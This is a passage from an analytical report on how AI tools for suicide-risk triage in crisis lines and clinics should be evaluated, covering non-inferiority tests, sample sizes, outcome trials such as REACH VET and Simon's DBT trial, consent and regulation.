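Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support*, make a similar case for chatbots. They argue that a chatbot that will only give a standard hotline referral may harm users who have no other support and discourage them from seeking help again. They want chatbots to ask directly about risk, keep talking, and work out with the user what help is feasible. Several of them have worked for Microsoft, which sells chatbots, but they do not claim that chatbots match people, and they want chatbots to tell users that trained humans are more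 reliable.

For many chatbot users, the current alternative is a link to a crisis line. MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* (2026) calls such a link the "gold standard" for a safe response, yet only about half of US adults say they would contact 988 when suicidal. Transformer's *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, a commentary, objects that current regulation assumes chatbot providers must prevent suicide, a standard that no crisis line could meet either.

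However, "better than nothing" is a fair test only for people who would otherwise have received no help. An unanswered caller clearly fits that description, but a chatbot company cannot tell which of its users would otherwise have phoned a friend. Nearly three-quarters of the people in crisis in the Anderson survey had sought some kind of help, so the test would be too low a standard for most of them.

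### Testing whether AI is no worse

A study that finds no significant difference between AI and counsellors does not show that they are equally good, because a small study can easily miss a large difference. Researchers can avoid this problem with a non-inferiority test, in which they specify in advance the largest shortfall they will accept (the non-inferiority margin). The AI passes only if the results rule out a shortfall that large.

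Suppose counsellors have a sensitivity of 56% and the margin is 5 percentage points, so the study has to show that the AI's sensitivity is less than 5 points lower. The researchers accept a 5% chance of passing an AI system that is exactly 5 points worse (the one-sided error). They also want an 80% chance of passing one that is truly equal (the power). If counsellors rate one group of callers and the AI rates another, the number of people with the outcome in each group, or arm, must be about

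n = 2 × 0.56 × (1 − 0.56) × (1.645 + 0.842)² ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,220.

The figures 1.645 and 0.842 are the bell-curve values for 5% error and 80% power. Only callers who go on to a suicidal act count towards sensitivity. If 7% do, researchers need to successfully follow up about 17,400 callers in each arm. At the Beijing hotline, researchers reached about 70% of the high-risk callers they tried to follow. At that rate, each arm would have to start with almost 25,000 callers.

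The study can be much smaller if the counsellor and the AI rate the same calls. In separate arms, one method may look better because it happened to get callers who were easier to judge. Having both rate the same callers removes that source of chance, and only the callers they disagree about affect the difference in sensitivity. If they disagree about 20% of the people who go on to a suicidal act, the study needs about 495 such people, which means following roughly 7,100 callers instead of 34,800. Even if their ratings were unrelated, following 17,400 callers would be enough.

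When the AI rates the same calls as the counsellors who conducted them, the study cannot show how well the AI would conduct a call. The counsellor's rating also affects what help the caller gets, which can make correct ratings look wrong.

The study must set a margin for specificity as well as sensitivity, because an AI system that flagged every caller would pass a test of sensitivity alone. The second margin adds little to the study's size, because 93% of callers can be used to estimate specificity.

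Setting the margin means deciding how many extra missed callers are acceptable. At a 7% rate, 5 points means up to 350 more missed people per 100,000 callers. If each new version only had to come within 5 points of the last, sensitivity could fall from 56% to 41% in three updates without a failed test. Each version should therefore have to match the original human standard. This is difficult when follow-up takes 12 months and a company may replace its model sooner.

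### A low bar

Clinicians predict self-harm so poorly that matching them may not mean much. The clinicians in the Woodford meta-analysis identified 31% of the patients who later harmed themselves, and flagging the same number of patients at random would have identified about 17%. An AI system that was 5 percentage points worse than the clinicians would lose more than a third of their small advantage over chance.

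Supporters of parity can reply that a low bar still leaves people about as safe as they are now, and that nothing stops developers from exceeding it. This works if the human practice is worth keeping, but English guidance tells clinicians not to use risk categories to decide who gets treatment. Software that assigned those categories as well as clinicians do would be just as unsuitable for making that decision.

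A parity test could address this by comparing the counsellor and the AI with other options. One is to offer a cheap response, such as a follow-up call, to everyone, which may be better than using the counsellor's or the AI's ratings to choose who gets it. Another is a questionnaire like the one in the Nock study, which predicted suicide attempts better than clinicians did.

### Unequal and repeated errors

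Equal averages can hide worse results for some groups. Suppose counsellors identify 56% of the people at risk among both English and Spanish speakers, and one caller in five speaks Spanish. An AI system that identified 60% of the English speakers at risk and 40% of the Spanish speakers would also average 56%, so it would meet the requirement despite making triage much worse for Spanish speakers.

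Testing each group separately would reveal this, but would require a very large study. For a group that makes up 5% of callers, a study with separate arms would have to follow about 350,000 callers per arm unless it deliberately recruited more of that group. A margin of 10 points would cut that number by three-quarters but allow a larger shortfall. It may be more realistic to test the largest groups before launch and monitor the others afterwards.

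The existing service is unequal too. GAO reports that 988 sends Spanish-language contacts to separate centres and sets no maximum waiting time for them, because its national backup centres work only in English. In a June poll by Ipsos (2026), 69% of LGBTQ+ people worried that contacting 988 might bring police, compared with 49% of others. AI that was somewhat less accurate for Spanish speakers could still help those who would otherwise hang up, which is a reason to compare the AI's results for each group with the help that group gets now.

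A further objection is that many people would depend on the same model. Someone who contacts a crisis line twice usually speaks to two counsellors. If each counsellor misses 44% of people at risk and their errors are unrelated, both will miss the person 19% of the time. A model with the same miss rate that repeats its mistakes will miss the person twice 44% of the time. The real gap is smaller, because counsellors share training and some callers hide their intentions from everyone. A service could narrow the gap further by sending repeat callers to a human. A parity test could detect it by counting people who are missed at every contact.

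AI with the same error rate as counsellors can also make far more errors if it assesses far more people. *Position paper on symbiotic intelligence in healthcare* warns that even fairly accurate models can produce enough false alarms to overload mental health services. The 988 Lifeline received about 155,000 contacts a week in 2024. If it also heard from one in ten of the 1.35 million people whose ChatGPT conversations show signs of suicidal planning or intent each week, its workload would nearly double, though many of these people live outside the US. Developers can reply that many of them do need help, but comparing the AI's individual ratings with counsellors' would not show whether anyone was available to give it.

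### What counsellors do besides rating risk

Counsellors also comfort people and help them plan how to stay safe, which an accuracy score would not measure. Pew Charitable Trusts describes a federal survey of 437 adults who had used 988, in which about 98% said it had helped and 88% said it had stopped them from engaging in suicidal behaviour. Two-thirds had made a plan with the counsellor for future suicidal thoughts, and those who had were more likely to report these benefits. People who agree to an interview are probably more satisfied than most, and the survey could not include anyone who had died.

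Some evidence suggests that the service as a whole saves lives. AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026) reports on a study that found 35,529 suicides among people aged 15 to 34 after the launch, compared with 39,901 projected from earlier trends. The reduction was 18.2% in the states where answered calls had increased most, but it was still 10.6% in states with low uptake, so much of the national fall may have had other causes. Even if 988 prevented some deaths, the study cannot separate the effect of counsellors' risk ratings from that of their support.

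This objection is strong against replacing counsellors with AI just because the AI matches their risk ratings. It is weaker when AI rates risk while a counsellor does the talking, because the caller still gets the counsellor's support. A parity standard can account for this by applying to each task separately. AI that conducts the conversation would then have to match counsellors at supporting callers and planning with them, as well as at judging risk.

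### AI alone or a counsellor with AI

If a counsellor will see the AI's rating, counsellors with the AI should be compared with counsellors without it. Testing the AI alone can mislead, because a counsellor using the AI may do better or worse than either would alone. The table shows what could happen if a counsellor and an AI system each had a sensitivity of 56% and a specificity of 75%, their errors were unrelated, and 70 of every 1,000 callers went on to a suicidal act.

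| Rule for flagging a caller | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct flags per 1,000 | False flags per 1,000 | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either one working alone | 56% | 75% | 39 | 233 | 14% |
| At least one sees high risk | 81% | 56% | 56 | 407 | 12% |
| Both see high risk | 31% | 94% | 22 | 58 | 27% |

Flagging callers when at least one rater sees high risk suits responses that do little harm. This rule has the highest net benefit of the three at a threshold of 5%. Requiring both raters to agree suits more intrusive responses. At a threshold of 20%, where four false flags cancel out one correct flag, it is the only rule that does more good than harm. Two raters who were each too inaccurate to justify such a response alone could therefore justify it together. In practice, the combination would gain less because their errors would overlap, especially if the model had learned from counsellors'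 ratings.

Many health systems run the model first, then have a clinician assess the patients it flags. This saves clinicians' time, but if they can dismiss a flag, the system in effect requires both to agree. That makes sense if both assess the same danger, but less sense if the model detects long-term risk from health records while the clinician notices a crisis that began yesterday, because each may then identify at-risk patients the other misses.

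Researchers could test whether clinicians should be able to cancel the model's flags by following the patients on whom clinicians and the model disagree. If patients flagged only by the model attempt suicide as often as those flagged by both, clinicians should not be able to cancel its flags. Disagreement is common enough to study, since VA clinicians had flagged only about 20–30% of the patients in the model's top 0.1%, depending on the count.

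A counsellor who sees an AI's suggestions may also behave differently. Pham, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026), in *Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling*, studied a copilot that drafts replies for counsellors at an Indian crisis line on WhatsApp. Between March and October 2025, 108 counsellors sent 94,209 messages while using it, and they did not substantially edit the draft for about 70% of these. When they did, they most often removed a question (55% of cases). Removing questions may have made the conversation gentler, but a crisis line would need to check that those questions were not about suicide.

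Of 56 counsellors who answered a survey, 98.2% found the copilot helpful, and some said in interviews that it had caught details they had missed. They were more divided about cases of suicide risk or self-harm, where 19.6% said it helped most and 14.3% said it helped least. The survey covered only counsellors who had used the copilot for at least a month, so it probably left out some who disliked it. The study did not measure what happened to clients. Pham and colleagues also cite conflicting research on people working with AI. In some studies, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than AI alone, while in others the combination did best.

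Long use of AI could also lower the human standard. One counsellor worried about not developing the skills to take phone calls, where the copilot would not be available. If counsellors got worse at working without AI, the AI would look better by comparison without having improved, and callers would be in more danger whenever the AI failed. A crisis line could guard against this by measuring counsellors' accuracy before it introduces AI and by having them work some shifts without it.

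## Requiring trials that measure what happens to people

A model can match or beat counsellors' risk ratings and still leave callers no better off, because a rating helps someone only if it leads to a response that works. Requiring outcome trials is meant to prevent this. Published trials have not yet shown that people fare better with AI triage, although there is little such evidence for human crisis lines either.

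### A good flag with a harmful response

A trial that involved no AI shows why accuracy is not enough. Gregory Simon, who led the work on the health-record model from seven US health systems, also led *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training* (2022). It covered 18,882 outpatients at four health systems who had all reported thoughts of death or self-harm on more than half of recent days in a routine depression questionnaire.

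A computer program randomly assigned each patient to one of three groups. One group continued with usual care alone. The trial offered each of the other two groups a program in addition to usual care. The first program was care management, in which a care manager messaged patients regularly, assessed their risk and arranged follow-up, within two business days for someone with a specific plan. The second was online training in four skills from dialectical behaviour therapy (DBT), such as paced breathing, with messages from a coach.

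| Group | Patients analysed | People who harmed themselves | Risk over 18 months | Hazard ratio (97.5% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual care | 6,187 | 162 | 3.27% | – |
| Care management | 6,230 | 172 | 3.27% | 1.07 (0.84 to 1.37) |
| Skills training | 6,227 | 206 | 3.92% | 1.29 (1.02 to 1.64) |

The hazard ratio compares the rate of events in a group with the rate under usual care, and 1 means no difference. Care management made no clear difference. Among patients offered skills training, about one more in every 150 harmed themselves than under usual care. The evidence of harm is not strong, because the interval barely excludes 1, and the intervals for severe self-harm and for a broader definition of self-harm both include it. But the result makes a worthwhile benefit very unlikely.

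The flag worked much as expected. *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt* (Simon, Beck and colleagues, 2016), the trial's protocol, had predicted that about 4% of flagged patients would attempt suicide within 18 months, which is close to what happened under usual care. The response also looked sensible, since full skills-based therapy reduces risk among people who have recently attempted suicide. An accuracy study would have supported using the questionnaire without revealing that one of the two programs might do harm.

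Nobody knows why the skills training did worse. Rethinking Clinical Trials' *UH3 Project*, a page about the trial, reports that risk was highest among patients who started a program and stopped within three months. The training may have disappointed people who were already struggling, or people in more danger may have been more likely to stop. Only 39% of patients offered the training and 31% of those offered care management took an active part.

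In comments quoted by Psychiatric News (2022), Simon's team limited its finding to these low-intensity programs, especially when offered to so broad a group. The team did not conclude that health systems should stop looking for suicide risk. The response to identified risk is a weak point elsewhere too. *Suicide Prevention in Youth*, a 2025 review, reports that none of the recent large randomised trials it covered showed a reduction in young people's suicidal thoughts or attempts. One app did seem to help those who had recently attempted suicide, as hospital admission seemed to in the study of veterans by Ross and colleagues.

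With a more sensitive model, more people at risk would have been identified and offered the skills training, which may have raised their risk further.

### What trials of AI have measured

*Artificial Intelligence in Suicide Prevention* (2025), a systematic review with searches up to May 2025, found six randomised trials with 793 participants and rated the certainty of their evidence as low or very low. These numbers overstate how much researchers have tested AI, because four of the trials, with 603 of the participants, tested talking therapies, and researchers only later used their data to build a model. No patient in those four trials received different care because of a model's rating.

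One of the four involved 140 veterans at high risk of suicide. The researchers used a model to estimate which of two treatments would have suited each veteran better. Veterans who had happened to get that treatment had fewer suicidal events over 12 months than those who had got the other. This is a reasonable way to develop a rule for allocating treatment, but the rule still needs its own trial.

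Only two of the six trials randomised an AI tool. Salmi, Mérelle and colleagues ran one of them at 113, the Dutch suicide prevention helpline, and reported it in *Real-time assistance in suicide prevention helplines using a deep learning-based recommender system*. They gave some counsellors a tool that searched 3,816 earlier chats that users had rated positively. It found the five moments most similar to the current conversation and displayed what the counsellor in each had written next as a suggested reply. The tool did not rate anyone's risk.

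The main outcome was counsellors' own rating, from 1 to 10, of how well they had handled difficult situations during a shift. Those with the tool averaged 7.5 and those without it 7.9, a difference that chance could easily explain. The trial included 48 counsellors instead of the planned 74.

The 2025 review describes this trial too favourably. It reports that counsellors responded faster with the tool and found its suggestions helpful in 83% of cases. But Salmi and colleagues found no significant difference in response time (44 seconds against 47), and the 83% comes from the researchers, who judged that the tool offered something usable in 53 of the 64 cases where a counsellor consulted it at a suitable moment. In many other cases, counsellors consulted it after replying.

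The other trial took place on Koko, a mental health app where users support one another. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention*, Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock tested automated messages for users whose posts a classifier had flagged as showing acute distress. The messages addressed common reasons for not contacting a crisis service. According to the 2025 review, use of crisis services was 23% higher among users who got the messages than among those who got usual care. Because the classifier had flagged users in both groups, the trial is better evidence about the messages than about the classifier. Follow-up lasted only a few hours, and one of the three researchers worked for Koko.

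Walsh and colleagues came closer to testing triage in their 2025 trial of alerts based on Vanderbilt's risk model. The trial took place in three neurology clinics that did not routinely ask about suicide. The model scored patients at check-in and triggered an alert if their predicted risk of a suicide attempt within 30 days was at least 2%. It did so at 596 of 7,732 visits. At about half of those 596 visits, a window interrupted the doctor and recommended assessing suicide risk. At the rest, the record showed only an icon, which the doctor could open or ignore.

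*Randomized Controlled Comparative Effectiveness Trial of Risk Model-Guided Clinical Decision Support*, an earlier version of the paper by Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, gives the full results. Doctors decided to assess the patient at 42% of visits with the interrupting alert and 4% of those with the icon. But the notes documented an assessment at only 22% of visits with the interrupting alert, compared with about 8% of visits in the same clinics a year earlier.

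Both groups used the model, so the trial compares two ways of displaying a score and cannot show whether the score helps. Neither group had a documented suicide attempt within 30 days, though the model's predictions implied at least 12 across the trial's 596 visits. The extra assessments are unlikely to have prevented them all, so the model probably overestimated risk in neurology patients, unless some attempts never reached the hospital's records.

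*The Use of Voice-Based AI in 988 Crisis Counseling*, a trial listed on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, tests LyssnCrisis, software that gives counsellors feedback on how they assessed a caller's suicide risk. The trial will compare 12 weeks of this feedback with ordinary supervision for about 50 counsellors. In February 2026 it was still enrolling and had no results. A human makes every triage decision in the trial, so a good result would support using AI to train counsellors rather than to triage callers.

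### Studies that count attempts and deaths

*Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* is the main study of whether people fared better after an AI system flagged them. The VA introduced the program, known as REACH VET, everywhere at about the same time, so there was no randomised comparison. The study instead compares changes in four groups, 173,313 people in all.

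Comparing patients before and after the flag would not have been enough. The model flags people when their risk is unusually high, so many of them would improve anyway. The researchers dealt with this in three steps:

1. Among patients in the top 0.1% of predicted risk, the share with a documented suicide attempt fell by 10 percentage points from the six months before the flag to the six months after.
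2. Among patients just below the cut-off, who were not in the program, it fell by 4 points. The extra fall in the top group was therefore 6 points.
3. The researchers then applied the model to records from 2014 and 2015, before the program existed. The extra fall in the top group was 4 points even then, which leaves 2 points that the program might explain.

Adjusting for age and sex raised the estimate from 2 points to 5. Its exact size is hard to rely on because adjusting for just two characteristics changed it so much. The direction is more believable, because clinicians who watch a patient closely should notice more attempts, which would make the program look worse. Flagged patients also had more new safety plans, fewer psychiatric admissions and slightly fewer missed appointments.

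The study did not detect a fall in deaths. In the six months after entering the top tier, 84 of 30,288 patients (0.28%) died by suicide, compared with 92 of 36,602 (0.25%) before the program. The researchers calculated that they would have needed at least 430,598 observations, about three times as many as they had, to detect a 10% reduction in deaths. The study gives some evidence of fewer attempts and almost none about deaths. It also concerns an algorithm that the VA replaced in 2025.

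*Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial* (Stumbo, Hooker and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that comes much closer to meeting the outcome-trial standard. The trial puts the model from Simon's seven health systems into more than 50 mental health clinics with about 395,000 patients, and its main outcome is suicide attempts. If the model flags a patient, the clinician is supposed to do a full risk assessment, even if the patient has denied suicidal thoughts on the questionnaire. Clinicians then decide on treatment as they usually would.

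Enrolment was due to end in July 2025. It is unclear how small a benefit the trial could detect. The protocol gives the detectable difference as 1.5 percentage points, but an attempt is expected after only 0.6% of visits, so the rate cannot fall by that much.

| AI tool | Comparison | Main measure | Suicidal acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply suggestions at 113 | No tool | Counsellors' confidence | Not measured |
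| Koko's automated messages | Usual care on the app | Use of crisis services | Not measured |
| Vanderbilt's interrupting alert | An icon based on the same score | Decisions to assess risk | None documented |
| LyssnCrisis | Ordinary supervision | No results yet | No results yet |
| REACH VET | Earlier patients and those below the cut-off | Use of care, attempts and deaths | Fewer attempts, no clear change in deaths |
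| Risk model in over 50 clinics | The clinics before they used it | Suicide attempts | Protocol only |

### Whether human crisis lines meet the same standard

It would be inconsistent to demand outcome trials of AI because lives are at stake while ignoring the lack of them for crisis lines staffed by people. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* (Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner, 2020) reviewed 33 studies of whether crisis lines work and rated 80% of them at high risk of bias. Only two were randomised trials.

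About half of the studies measured only what happened during or just after the call. In one, raters listened to 100 calls to an Australian children's helpline and judged that callers became less suicidal during the call, though 14% were still suicidal at the end. The improvement is encouraging, but people tend to call at their worst moments, and some would have felt better an hour later without calling. Many studies also excluded the callers at highest risk.

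The better of the two randomised trials tested a training course in suicide intervention at the US crisis line network that became 988. Centres received the training in a random order, and observers listened to 1,507 calls in 2008 and 2009. Hoffberg and colleagues report that callers who spoke to a trained counsellor had 1.74 times the odds of becoming less suicidal during the call. The trial did not follow callers afterwards, and because every caller reached a counsellor, it could not show whether having a crisis line prevents suicide.

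No ethics board would let researchers randomly deny people access to crisis lines, so evidence about deaths has to come from events such as the launch of 988. According to AJMC, Patel, Liu and Jena's study of that launch, described earlier, found 11.0% fewer suicides than forecast among people aged 15 to 34 (95% confidence interval, 8.7% to 13.1%).

Several checks support the idea that 988 contributed to the fall in young people's suicides. Cancer deaths did not change in the same way, which makes a general error in the forecasting method less likely. England had no similar change in its crisis line and no similar fall. Among Americans aged 65 and over, who use 988 less, the fall was only 4.5%.

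The comparison between states suggests a smaller effect than the headline figure. Answered calls rose by 146% in the ten high-uptake states, where suicides were 18.2% below the forecast, and by 24% in the ten low-uptake states, where they were 10.6% below it. A straight line through these two results implies that suicides would be about 9% below the forecast in a state where calls did not grow. Two points are a very crude basis for a line, and a simpler phone number might help in ways that call volume doesn't capture.

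The launch also combined a shorter number with $1.5 billion of government spending on capacity and staff, and the study cannot separate their effects. Harvard Gazette's *Simpler is better when it comes to saving lives* (2026) emphasises the shorter number.

Human crisis lines therefore do not meet the outcome-trial standard. Defenders of the standard can reply that a trial would compare a crisis line that uses AI with one that doesn't, so nobody would lose access to a counsellor. The training trial shows that crisis lines can randomise a change in how they work. The defenders' reply is weaker when AI would answer people who currently reach nobody, because a bad AI system would not be replacing a human service for them.

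### How many people a trial needs

Suicide is so rare that an outcome trial has to be enormous. If *p*₁ is the share of people with the outcome under the current service and *p*₂ the share with AI, each arm needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

people. The 1.96 allows a 5% chance of finding a difference in either direction when there is none, and the 0.842 again stands for 80% power.

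Callers to the Veterans Crisis Line died by suicide at a rate of 298 per 100,000 over the following year. A trial would need about 118,000 people in each arm to detect a 20% reduction in that rate, to about 238 per 100,000. If the trial measured suicidal acts instead, at the Beijing hotline's rate of 7% a year, it would need about 4,700 people in each arm to detect a 20% reduction, to 5.6%.

| Reduction to detect | People per arm, deaths at 298 per 100,000 | People per arm, suicidal acts at 7% |
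|---|---|---|
| 10% | 499,000 | 19,900 |
| 20% | 118,000 | 4,700 |
| 50% | 15,800 | 630 |

A trial with deaths as its outcome would be feasible only for a national service. Hannemann and colleagues' study of the Veterans Crisis Line covered 158,927 callers over six years, fewer than the 236,000 people a trial would need across its two arms. The whole 988 network receives about 155,000 contacts a week, so it could find enough people quickly, but many are anonymous and researchers could not match them to death records. Their suicide rate is probably also lower than veterans', which would require an even larger trial.

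Low take-up also means a trial needs more participants. The REACH VET evaluation reports that by late 2018, staff had reached about 61% of newly flagged patients. If a response prevents a fifth of suicidal acts among the people it reaches, but reaches only 61% of those flagged, the overall reduction is about 12%, and the trial has to be roughly 2.7 times as large as it would be if everyone were reached. At the 31% take-up of Simon's care management program, it has to be about ten times as large.

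A trial can be far smaller if its outcome combines suicide attempts with deaths, but a response could reduce attempts without reducing deaths. A service that ran the smaller trial would have to accept uncertainty about whether its response reduced deaths, or pool its results with those of other services.

### Designs that need fewer people

Researchers can reduce the size of a trial most by randomising only the people whom the model flags. Suppose the model from Simon's seven health systems flags the 5% of visits with the highest predicted risk, which precede 43% of suicide attempts, and the response prevents a fifth of those attempts. Attempts across all patients would then fall by only about 9%. Because attempts follow just 0.6% of all visits, a trial that included everyone would need around 340,000 visits per arm. Attempts follow 5.4% of flagged visits, so a trial of those visits alone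 would need about 6,200 per arm.

In such a trial, the model scores everyone, but clinicians see the flags for only half of the people it picks out. Researchers therefore have a list of people at high risk about whom they have told nobody. This can be defended because those people get the care they would have had without the study, and Simon's trial shows that acting on such a list can do harm. The trial would still need an exception for immediate danger, so that the counsellor is told if anyone in either group says that an attempt is in progress. It also would not detect harm to people the model had not flagged, such as harm caused by clinicians becoming less alert to them.

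On a crisis line, it may be impractical to show a counsellor the AI's rating for one caller and hide it for the next. The line could randomise whole centres instead, but callers to the same centre tend to have similar outcomes, so each one adds less information. The number of people needed grows by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC,

where *m* is the number of people per centre and ICC, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike they are. Stumbo and colleagues assume an ICC of 0.01. With 500 callers per centre, that multiplies the 4,700 callers per arm by about six, to 28,300, or 57 centres in each arm. Randomising shifts of 20 callers would need only about 5,600 callers per arm at the same ICC. The drawback is that counsellors would work on both kinds of shift and might carry over what they had learned from the AI, which would hide some of its effect.

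In a staggered roll-out, or stepped-wedge trial, every centre eventually gets the AI, but in random order. Each centre serves partly as its own comparison, which is useful because centres differ so much in how often they send emergency services. The design also suits managers who don't want to withhold a promising tool. Stumbo and colleagues chose it for that reason, while conceding that it is less rigorous than keeping some clinics without the model throughout. Because more centres use the AI as time passes, researchers have to separate its effect from everything else that changes. That would be difficult for 988, where contacts rose by nearly half in two years.

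Intermediate outcomes, such as waiting times or completed safety plans, allow much smaller trials. Walsh and colleagues needed only 75 patients per arm to compare decisions to assess risk. These outcomes are good evidence when they are closely linked to people's welfare. If software moves callers who are attempting suicide to the front of the queue, the time until a counsellor answers them matters in itself, provided the trial also counts callers who hang up. Use of a crisis service, the outcome measured on Koko, is weaker evidence because its benefit depends on how much the service helps people.

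A decline in suicidal thoughts falls in between. It matters to the person whatever happens later, and it is common enough to study in hundreds of people instead of thousands. But because suicidal thoughts poorly predict who will attempt suicide, a decline in them does not necessarily mean fewer attempts.

Running a model silently, as Vanderbilt did from 2019, can prepare for a trial but cannot replace one, because it doesn't show what staff would do with the alerts. It does show how many alerts staff would receive and whether the model works on local patients, before alerts prompt any help that could prevent the predicted attempts.

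After launch, a service could keep measuring the AI's effect by leaving a small random share of contacts on the old procedure. If that share were one in 20 and the baseline rate of suicidal acts were 7%, the service could detect a 20% relative difference with about 2,700 people on the old procedure and 52,000 on the new one. An even split would require fewer people in total, but this design gives nearly all of them the new system. Without a comparison group, the service could not easily tell whether the AI was responsible for a rise or fall in suicides.

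### Consent, stopping rules and changing models

Asking for consent burdens people in crisis and can also distort the results of a triage trial. Walsh and colleagues obtained a waiver partly because the consent process might itself have prompted doctors to ask about suicide, the behaviour they wanted to measure. In Simon's trial, people who consented might have differed from those a health system would eventually contact, so the researchers randomised everyone eligible, contacted only those in the two program groups, and let them decline.

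US rules allow such a waiver only if the research adds no more than minimal risk. Simon and colleagues discussed at length with ethics boards and federal officials whether a study of people at high risk could qualify. They agreed to separate the danger patients were already in from any danger the study added. That reasoning is sound, but a program that everyone had classed as minimal-risk may still have increased self-harm. AI that could send police to someone's home would be much harder to describe as minimal-risk.

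Companies can test changes on users with less scrutiny. A press account reproduced on downes.ca describes an experiment that Koko ran as "nonhuman subjects research", which meant participants lost some of their usual protections. This may not be the same Koko trial as the one above. Koko's founder, Rob Morris, argued that asking for consent might have discouraged people from taking part. Simon's team had a similar concern, but independent ethics boards reviewed its plan and a safety board monitored the results.

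Trials also need rules for stopping early. In most mental health trials, researchers review each suicide attempt to decide whether the treatment caused it. Simon's team expected several hundred attempts, and reviewing them one by one could not have shown whether the programs had caused any. So a statistician compared self-harm between the groups three times a year and reported to the safety board. The team planned to stop early only for harm, because it expected to finish randomising patients before it could detect a benefit.

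Such checks are slow because health records of an attempt can take three months or more to arrive, and reliably detecting an increase as large as the one in the skills training group would take about 2,800 people per arm at a rate of 7%. A trial of AI triage should therefore also track faults that appear sooner, such as blank replies, missed statements of intent or a jump in police dispatches. Attempt counts that combine the groups help little with these checks. The routine reports to the safety board in the Stumbo trial give totals across all sites, and a rise in those totals could come from the model or from something else.

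AI models change faster than outcome trials finish. Simon's team began randomising patients in March 2015 and published its results in February 2022. A chatbot company may replace its model many times in seven years, and the trial's results would apply to a product that no longer exists.

One way to handle model updates during a trial is to freeze the model, allowing only urgent safety fixes. The result would be clear, but it would apply to an outdated system. Another is to test the whole service, including its rules for updating the model, and require each new version to pass fixed checks before it goes live. A good result would then apply to later versions only to the extent that those checks detect the faults that matter. A service could also run the old and new versions side by side and randomly assign some contacts to each, but every comparison would need thousands of people. Updates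 are less of a problem when testing a component such as a follow-up call, because evidence that the call helps people at a given level of risk should still hold if the software that selects them changes.

### What the FDA asked its advisers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require evidence before a company sells software as a medical device. In November 2025, its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, met to discuss generative AI devices for mental health. The FDA asked the panel what evidence companies should provide before selling such devices and how they should monitor the devices afterwards. The FDA's main example was a hypothetical prescription chatbot that provides therapy to adults with depression.

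A trial designed for that example would probably measure symptoms of depression and would be far too small to show how the chatbot affects suicide risk. With 200 patients per arm and a 7% rate of suicidal acts, researchers would expect 14 people in the comparison group to engage in a suicidal act. They would probably fail to detect a difference even if the chatbot halved that number, and could easily miss a substantial increase.

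The FDA's authority also depends on what a company intends its product to do. A general chatbot that nobody markets as a treatment can fall outside medical device rules and the therapy laws in Illinois and Nevada, even if many suicidal people confide in it.
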